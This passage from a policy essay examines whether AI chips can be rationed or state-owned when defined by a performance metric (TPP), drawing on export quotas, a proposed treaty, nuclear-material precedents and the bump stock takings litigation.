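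Scher and colleagues pair the chip limit with limits on training, which count total operations and so take time into account. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be banned, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore break the approval rule fairly quickly but would struggle to break the ban.

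The American remote access limit is 47 times as high as the treaty's chip limit. A customer using 757 H200s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 39 days. The limits differ so much because the US government wants to keep large volumes of computing from particular foreign companies while encouraging everyone else to buy American chips. The treaty would apply to everyone, and its limit is meant to leave inspectors with few places where someone could hide a forbidden project.

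### Why a compute total depends on a forecast

The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium starts from physics. In a small piece of plutonium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for a chain reaction to continue. A bare sphere of the densest plutonium metal can sustain one at around 10 kilograms, and a designer can use less by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons. The IAEA's exact figure also depends on judgment about weapon designs and losses in processing. Still, plutonium's properties don't change, so better measurements would reduce any error in the figure.

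Without a comparable starting point, BIS based the company quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule on the size of the chip clusters that developers would need to train the largest models, and on how fast those clusters would grow. It set each quota about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

We can infer BIS's forecast from the quota schedule. If the quota for early 2026 was a year behind the most advanced models, BIS thought in early 2025 that those models needed about 1.9 billion TPP, or 120,000 H100s. Likewise, it expected them to need about 320,000 H100s by early 2026. The quota tripled in the first year and grew 2.7 times in the second.

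Such a quota can fail even if every exporter obeys it and every calculation is correct. If developers had found a way to train the best models with a third of the chips, users on the quota would have caught up with the frontier. If clusters had grown much faster than BIS expected, those users would have fallen two or three years behind instead of one. BIS planned to review the quotas every year. It set none beyond 2027, citing changes in national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry.

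Scher and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they chose low limits to be cautious. They also expect models at any given scale to become more capable as methods and data improve, and they therefore propose restricting research on those methods as well. If the restriction worked, it would keep the treaty's limits from becoming outdated, but it would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Nuclear negotiators could set a quantity of plutonium without having to restrict research into making plutonium more explosive.

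### How rough the unit can be

Rationing by TPP may still be possible, since people have rationed goods with crude units before. In the Second World War, Britain rationed most foods by weight but meat by price. With a weekly allowance of about a shilling, a shopper could buy a small piece of a good cut or a larger piece of a cheap one. Officials didn't have to decide how much brisket equalled a lamb chop, and the system kept working for years after the war.

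TPP has some of the same advantages, since anyone with a datasheet can calculate it. It easily distinguishes a country with 1,000 advanced chips from one with 100,000. Users know their own work better than officials do, so letting them choose between 757 H200s and 214 B300s may waste less than having officials assign particular models. An allocation agency can also revise the quota each year if it proves too generous.

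The acceptable error depends on what the quota is for. The choice between H200s and B300s changes a user's 16-bit arithmetic by a factor of 1.56, which is how much clusters grow in about five months at the growth rate in the first year of BIS's schedule. For memory bandwidth, the factor is 2.1, or about eight months of growth. Errors of that size matter little for keeping a country at a tenth of the frontier, but a great deal for keeping a company 12 months behind, as the AI Diffusion Rule aimed to do.

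The errors also wouldn't cancel out, because users would pick chips that TPP undercounts for their purposes. Shoppers did the same with rationed meat, but chip makers could design a new product to suit the rules within a year or two, which farmers couldn't do. The AI Diffusion Rule counted only 3A090.a chips toward a country's quota. An H200 slowed to a TPP of 4,790 would have had a performance density of about 5.88, just below the 5.92 that would have put it in that category. It would have kept 30% of the original's arithmetic speed and, if Nvidia left the memory alone, all of its memory bandwidth. A country could have imported any number of these chips without using its quota.

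BIS could respond by counting memory too, or by publishing an exchange rate for each chip model, much as the Atomic Energy Commission set a price for uranium at each level of enrichment. The Commission could calculate all its prices from the costs of natural uranium and separative work, but BIS would have to add an entry for every new chip and decide whether to rate it for training or for running AI models.

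## Owning chips by definition: the argument and its objections

Officials can correct a bad quota the next year. They would find a bad ownership law harder to undo, because it determines who may sell a chip, borrow against it or throw it away. The case against owning AI chips by performance goes like this:

1. Title needs an object whose status people can find out, and that keeps its status.
2. Under a performance definition, a chip's status depends on a threshold that moves and that manufacturers design around.
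3. So either nobody can be sure who owns a given chip, or the state owns the wrong chips.

### A law that takes every chip above 4,800

Suppose Congress copied the ownership clause of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. From a set date, the government would own every chip in the United States with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including chips that people made or imported later. The manufacturer's published figures would determine the TPP, as they do under the export rules, and an agency could move the threshold. Here is what would happen to four Nvidia products:

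| Product | TPP | Owner | When title passes | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 gaming card, bought in 2023 | 5,285 | government | the day the law takes effect | market value |
| H20 | 2,368 | buyer | never, unless the agency changes the definition | none |
| L40 data center card, bought under the law before the agency lowers the threshold to 2,400 | 2,896 | buyer, then government | the day the lower threshold takes effect | disputed |
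| A100, bought before the law, when the agency later raises the threshold to 10,000 | 4,992 | government, then unclear | the day the law takes effect | market value, paid at the start |

The owner of the RTX 4090 might be a teenager who has never heard of the law. If Congress also copied the 1946 rule on possession, the teenager would need the agency's permission to keep the card after sixty days. The law would not apply to an RTX 4080, which scores 3,118. Congress could exempt gaming cards, but then data centers would have a reason to buy them, and ownership would depend on how Nvidia marketed each product.

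The government would own the RTX 4090, a gaming card, but not the H20, a data center chip that is much better at running large models. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fits on one H20 but needs at least three RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes of memory each. The H20 also reads its memory about four times as fast as an RTX 4090 does.

### What the government would owe

The government can owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment even if officials don't carry the property away. *CFC allegation that govt ordered destruction of bump stocks pleaded physical takings* (2025), a post on a property law blog, quotes a ruling that a legal requirement is enough. That ruling relied on a 2015 Supreme Court case about raisin growers who had to give the government part of their crop.

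The RTX 4090 is therefore an easy case. No earlier law limited the owner's right to keep it, so the government would have to pay. The L40 is harder, and the closest guide is the long dispute over bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Since 1986 federal law has banned private possession of machine guns, except those that people lawfully owned when the ban took effect. Congress defined a machine gun by how it operates, and in December 2018 the Justice Department decided that bump stocks met this definition. It gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in.

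Bump stock owners sued for compensation, and an appeals court rejected their claim in 2021. The court reasoned that their devices did not exist before the 1986 ban, so the owners' title had always been subject to the ban and to any valid agency interpretation of it (*McCutchen v. United States*, reproduced by FindLaw). Officials had cleared bump stocks in ten letters between 2008 and 2017, but the court held that these letters created no property right because the agency had reserved the power to change its position (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021).

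Government lawyers could likewise argue that the L40's buyer knew, or could have known, that the agency might lower the threshold. If a court agreed, the buyer would lose the card without compensation, even with an official letter confirming that the card was private property. Someone who had bought an L40 before Congress passed the law would have a much better claim to compensation.

The comparison is imperfect, because the Justice Department was interpreting words that Congress had fixed. An agency that cut the threshold from 4,800 to 2,400 would be changing the rule itself. In the bump stock case, Flint, Riley and colleagues asked the Supreme Court whether giving an agency general power to make rules limits an owner's title (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2022). The Court declined to hear the case, which left the question open.

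In 2024 the Supreme Court decided in a separate case that bump stocks were not machine guns, which revived the claims for compensation. In June 2026, the ruling in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States* (Smith 2026) allowed the leading manufacturer to pursue a claim for more than 85,000 destroyed devices. The manufacturer values them at $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $102 million in total. The ruling decided only that the claim was plausible, so the manufacturer has not yet won. Oddly, owners who lost while the courts assumed the rule was valid have a second chance because it was invalid.

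Congress could avoid the L40 dispute by promising to compensate owners, as it did in 1946 for materials that the Commission added later. That promise cost little because private owners held so little of the material. But if American data centers held four million covered chips worth $20,000 each, a hypothetical but not excessive estimate, the first round of compensation would cost $80 billion.

The government might also have to pay for patents. Smith also let the bump stock manufacturer seek compensation for ten patents that the ban had made "effectively useless". In 1946, Congress revoked patents useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons and promised to pay for them. Nvidia's patents would probably keep more of their value, because the government would still want to buy chips.

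Conversely, once the threshold rises to 10,000, the A100 no longer meets the definition, but the government may still own it. When Congress ended compulsory ownership of nuclear material in 1964, it repealed the requirement and also added a sentence, reprinted by CustomsMobile, to extinguish the government's title. The Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, so an agency would probably need clear permission from Congress to give chips back by raising a threshold.

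Even with permission, someone has to bear the loss in value. Suppose the government paid $8,000 for the A100 and the chip is worth $3,000 when the threshold rises. If the government sells it, taxpayers lose $5,000. If the government returns it free to the former owner, who also keeps the original payment, taxpayers lose the full $8,000.

### Does title have to last?

Ownership can rest on a boundary that moves. In many American states, the government owns the beds of navigable rivers, and the boundary with private land shifts as the banks gradually move. A farmer may gain or lose a strip of field over twenty years, but the state still owns the riverbed. Courts in many states also keep landowners from gaining land by redesigning the bank, so someone who builds a jetty to catch silt can't claim the new land.

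So the first premise is too strong as stated. Owners can accept a status that changes, provided it changes slowly and anyone can check it easily. The river meets these conditions because a surveyor can inspect it. A performance threshold could drop from 4,800 to 2,400 overnight, and inspecting the chip would not reveal the change.

The requirement that people can find out an object's status holds up better. The bump stock dispute shows how hard a functional definition can be to apply, even when it contains no number. According to the FindLaw text, officials decided in 2002 that a spring-loaded device was not a machine gun, then reversed themselves in 2006. They went on to clear a series of devices without springs but banned those in 2018, and the Supreme Court rejected the ban in 2024. Congress hadn't changed the relevant wording in all that time. If the definition had determined title, the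 official answer to who owned a springless bump stock would have changed twice.

A TPP threshold is clearer than "a single function of the trigger", since anyone with a datasheet can calculate a chip's TPP. But ownership would then depend on the datasheet. The RTX 4090D has a TPP of 4,707, so if Nvidia published a peak speed 2% higher, every 4090D in the country would become government property. If the law used actual speed instead, a gamer who ran the card's clock 2% faster could lose ownership of it.

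It would also be unclear when a new chip acquires its owner. While a die is still on the wafer, Nvidia may not have decided whether it will become an L40, which would be privately owned, or an RTX 4090, which would not. A bank lending against a factory's unfinished stock couldn't tell from the silicon which dies were good collateral.

A register would solve much of this. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips among their policy ideas, so that governments can see where chips are. A national register could also record ownership. Each covered chip would have an entry under its serial number, and a buyer would check the register before paying, much as a house buyer checks the land records. Officials would still use the performance definition to decide which chips to register, but a mistake in applying it wouldn't change anyone's title until an official made an entry.

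### Does the threshold have to move?

Congress could write a threshold of 4,800 into the law and give no agency the power to change it. An H200 made today would still score 15,832 in fifty years, so its status would be as stable as that of enriched uranium. Because the threshold would stay fixed, the government would never owe compensation for lowering it or have to return chips after raising it. But ordinary computers would soon exceed the threshold, and the government would own a great many of them.

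This is why people who write about regulating computing power usually want thresholds to change. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to review theirs at least once a year, because a control can become too loose or too strict. That is sensible for licensing, but under an ownership law every review could transfer property worth billions of dollars.

An agency might not manage to act every year anyway. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the legal obstacles to approving AI models and classifying AI research, and much of their analysis would apply to chips. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final rule can go through another 90 days of review. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Del Sozzo and colleagues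 found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, or rose about 38% every 240 days.

Courts could also reject the new number. Mark and Scher point out that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic importance, and must give a reasoned basis for its criteria. An agency would need to explain why it chose 4,800 rather than 4,000. BIS hasn't had to defend its thresholds this way because Congress exempted export controls from most of that review. Congress might not extend the exemption to a law that took property from Americans in the United States.

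Mark and Scher also doubt that the President could rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies in an emergency. They accept that advanced chips might count as scarce materials under it. But the law is meant to get resources to the government when it needs them, and a permanent claim to every fast chip in the country would be a very different use.

Fixing the threshold would not stop redesign. Nvidia has redesigned chips for China to get below the export thresholds, and under an ownership law every private buyer in the United States would want a chip that scored 4,799. Such a chip would have only 30% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but the imaginary law doesn't limit performance density, so Nvidia could put four small chips with that score on one board. The customer would own all four, which together would score 19,196, more than an H200.

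The second premise is therefore partly right. Congress can choose whether the threshold moves, though either choice would have drawbacks. It has much less control over what manufacturers build.

### Is a chip the counterpart of uranium?

The argument so far depends on equating a chip with a piece of uranium. Writers who have compared the two technologies disagree about whether uranium is the right counterpart.

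Sastry and colleagues, who liken a chip to a centrifuge, find the overall nuclear comparison encouraging because governments have managed nuclear risks for decades, largely by keeping careful records of who has what. They think governments could keep similar records of chips. The supply chain would make this easier, since some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips aren't radioactive, so border inspectors would find them harder to detect. These arguments support tracking chips regardless of who owns them.

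AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison with nuclear material, arguing that AI has no input that suppliers can keep from others as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest, but people smuggle chips, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce the number that developers need.

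The article calls plutonium and enriched uranium "specialized minerals" and contrasts them with knowledge that anyone can copy. This contrast is weaker than it looks. Nobody mines plutonium, uranium ore is fairly common, and both materials are scarce because the plants that make them are difficult to build. Advanced chips are scarce for the same reason. Their supply may become harder to control, but that prediction depends on how Chinese industry develops.

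The article's point about strategic value is more of a problem for an ownership law. According to the article, a country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. If so, strategic value doesn't jump when a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800. It doesn't jump at 20% enrichment either, but Congress never made title to nuclear material depend on that threshold.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need finite physical inputs, and they think governments can control computing power. Their main objection is that AI has no sharp division between civil and military uses. They overstate the contrast with nuclear technology when they describe enrichment to bomb grade and plutonium extraction as having no peaceful purpose. Research reactors have used weapon-grade fuel, and France extracts plutonium to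 make reactor fuel. Their claim about AI is stronger, since the same system could help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Even a perfect definition of a powerful chip therefore wouldn't separate good uses from bad ones.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest that an international body could track chips much as the IAEA monitors fissile material. They expect disputes over privacy and who would do the checking. Mark and Scher describe chips as possibly "the fissile material of the future", but then discuss models and research. None of these writers proposes state ownership of chips, so they did not need to ask whether a definition could support legal title.

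### Congress has owned things by function before

The strongest objection to the argument comes from the 1946 Act. If a chip is like a centrifuge, the relevant precedent is the production facility, which Congress defined by capability and still made government property. The definition exempted slow research equipment, so it depended on performance, though it left the threshold undefined. A version of it remains in the U.S. Code.

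So it is false that a state can never own things defined by performance. State ownership worked for production facilities because there were so few of them. The government had built the important ones, so when the operators at Hanford upgraded a reactor, its ownership was clear. Officials could decide each doubtful case individually. The Commission also licensed the manufacture of new facilities, so one was unlikely to be built without its knowledge.

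The exception for slow equipment also had a physical basis, since officials could compare a reactor's plutonium output with the amount in a bomb. They have no such figure for the number of operations a data center performs.

In 1946 Congress also let the Commission add new materials to the definition, so that definition wasn't fixed either. If the Commission had added neptunium, it would have taken title to all the neptunium in the country and had no reason to give it back later, because neptunium doesn't become less fissionable when better materials come along. An agency that added the H20 might want to remove it four years later because better chips had become available.

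This precedent gives some support to owning chips defined by performance, but more to owning large data centers, which are closer to nuclear plants in number, cost and visibility.

### Other ways to define the property

Congress could also stop using performance to define what the state owns, or use it only once for each chip. The table compares five alternatives using the four tests:

| Definition | Can inspectors measure it? | Does it stay the same? | Is it hard to design around? | Does it track danger? |
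|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | yes | yes | no | only as well as officials choose |
| Manufacturing process | yes | yes | yes | poorly |
| Advanced logic packaged with high-bandwidth memory | yes | yes | partly | fairly well at present |
| Whole cluster | yes, if it is large | no | partly | best |
| TPP threshold on the date of manufacture | yes, with good records | yes | no | less well as chips age |

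A law could list chips by product name, such as the H200 and the B300. Owners would know whether the law covered their chips, and a change in a formula couldn't bring in the L40. But Nvidia could get around the list by releasing an "H201" the following month. Congress could reduce this problem by naming the die instead, so that a chip would still be covered if Nvidia disabled some of the die's units. If the H20 uses the H100's die, as its performance suggests, naming that die would cover both. The same approach would treat the L40 and the RTX 4090 alike, so the government would have to take both or neither.

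The closest thing a chip has to an isotope is the physical structure of its transistors. That structure is set when the chip is made, an engineer can see it under an electron microscope, and a designer who goes back to an older process loses a great deal of speed. BIS already uses this property when it counts only dies with non-planar transistors toward a chip's area. But it would be absurd for the state to own every chip with such transistors, because that would include the processors in most recent phones and laptops.

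**Logic packaged with high-bandwidth memory.** A law could make the process definition much narrower by covering only packages that contain both non-planar logic and high-bandwidth memory. The H20, H200 and B300 would qualify, while phones, the L40 and the RTX 4090 would not. This definition would treat the H20 and the RTX 4090 more sensibly than a TPP threshold does, and applying it would not require a speed test.

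This definition also misclassifies some chips. It would cover some supercomputer processors and a few AMD gaming cards from 2017, but miss the wafer-sized processor from Cerebras, which keeps its working memory on the wafer itself. Other designers could switch to a different kind of memory, and an ownership law would give them a strong reason to try. For now, switching would make their memory much slower, so this definition is harder to evade than a TPP threshold. In ten years, the definition might also cover ordinary laptops.

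**Whole clusters.** The government could own any data center of a certain size or larger, as it once owned enrichment plants. This would cover the machines that can train the largest models and leave gamers alone. But a cluster's size can change from day to day. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 H100s, worth $3 billion at $30,000 each. A company with 99,999 could lose all of them by installing one more, so it would stop there or put the next chip in a different building.

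Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each might do the work of one with 100,000. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide one. They therefore recommend tracking chips more closely than data centers. An ownership law would be domestic regulation, for which they say tracking data centers may be enough because hiding is harder.

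A cluster threshold would also become outdated. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

**Date of manufacture.** Congress could keep the TPP threshold but apply it to each chip only once, on the day the chip is made. The L40 in the example would remain private after the threshold fell, and the A100 would stay with the government after it rose. Chips made before the law took effect would also remain private, which would remove most of the initial compensation cost. Congress did something similar in 1986, when it let people keep machine guns they already lawfully owned, and Smith says it did so partly to avoid paying a large amount of compensation.

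If ownership depended on the date of manufacture, identical chips would have different owners. An L40 made on March 31 might be private, while one made on April 1 belonged to the government. Manufacturers would rush to build more chips before each deadline, and some sellers would lie about dates. If the concern was keeping up with a rival, the exempt chips would matter less each year because newer ones would be much faster, but they would matter as much as ever if the concern was that a fixed amount of computing is dangerous.

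Congress could combine some of these ideas by requiring officials to classify each model by name before it goes on sale, record every covered chip in a register, and never change the status of a chip already sold. Title to a chip would then be about as certain as title to a car. The system would still depend on officials spotting each redesign before it goes on sale, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to start selling quickly.

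### Owning companies instead

The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 defines the computing power it covers in H100-equivalents. It limits who may hold chips without monitoring, but doesn't give the chips to the state. Scher and Thiergart use the American export criteria to identify AI chips for inspections and leave a fuller definition to later work.

Discussion of state ownership in 2026 has mostly been about the companies that develop AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. It also reports that President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in leading AI companies and that the US government already owns part of the chip maker Intel. The article predicts that the companies will remain private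 but come under closer government control, partly because a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation and the Constitution.

A government that buys shares in a company doesn't need to define an AI chip. Company records show who owns the shares, and that ownership is the same whether the company's processors score 4,700 or 56,000 on performance. If the government took over an AI developer completely, it would get all the chips the developer owned, including any H20s, but not the chips it rented from a cloud provider or those owned by a competitor.
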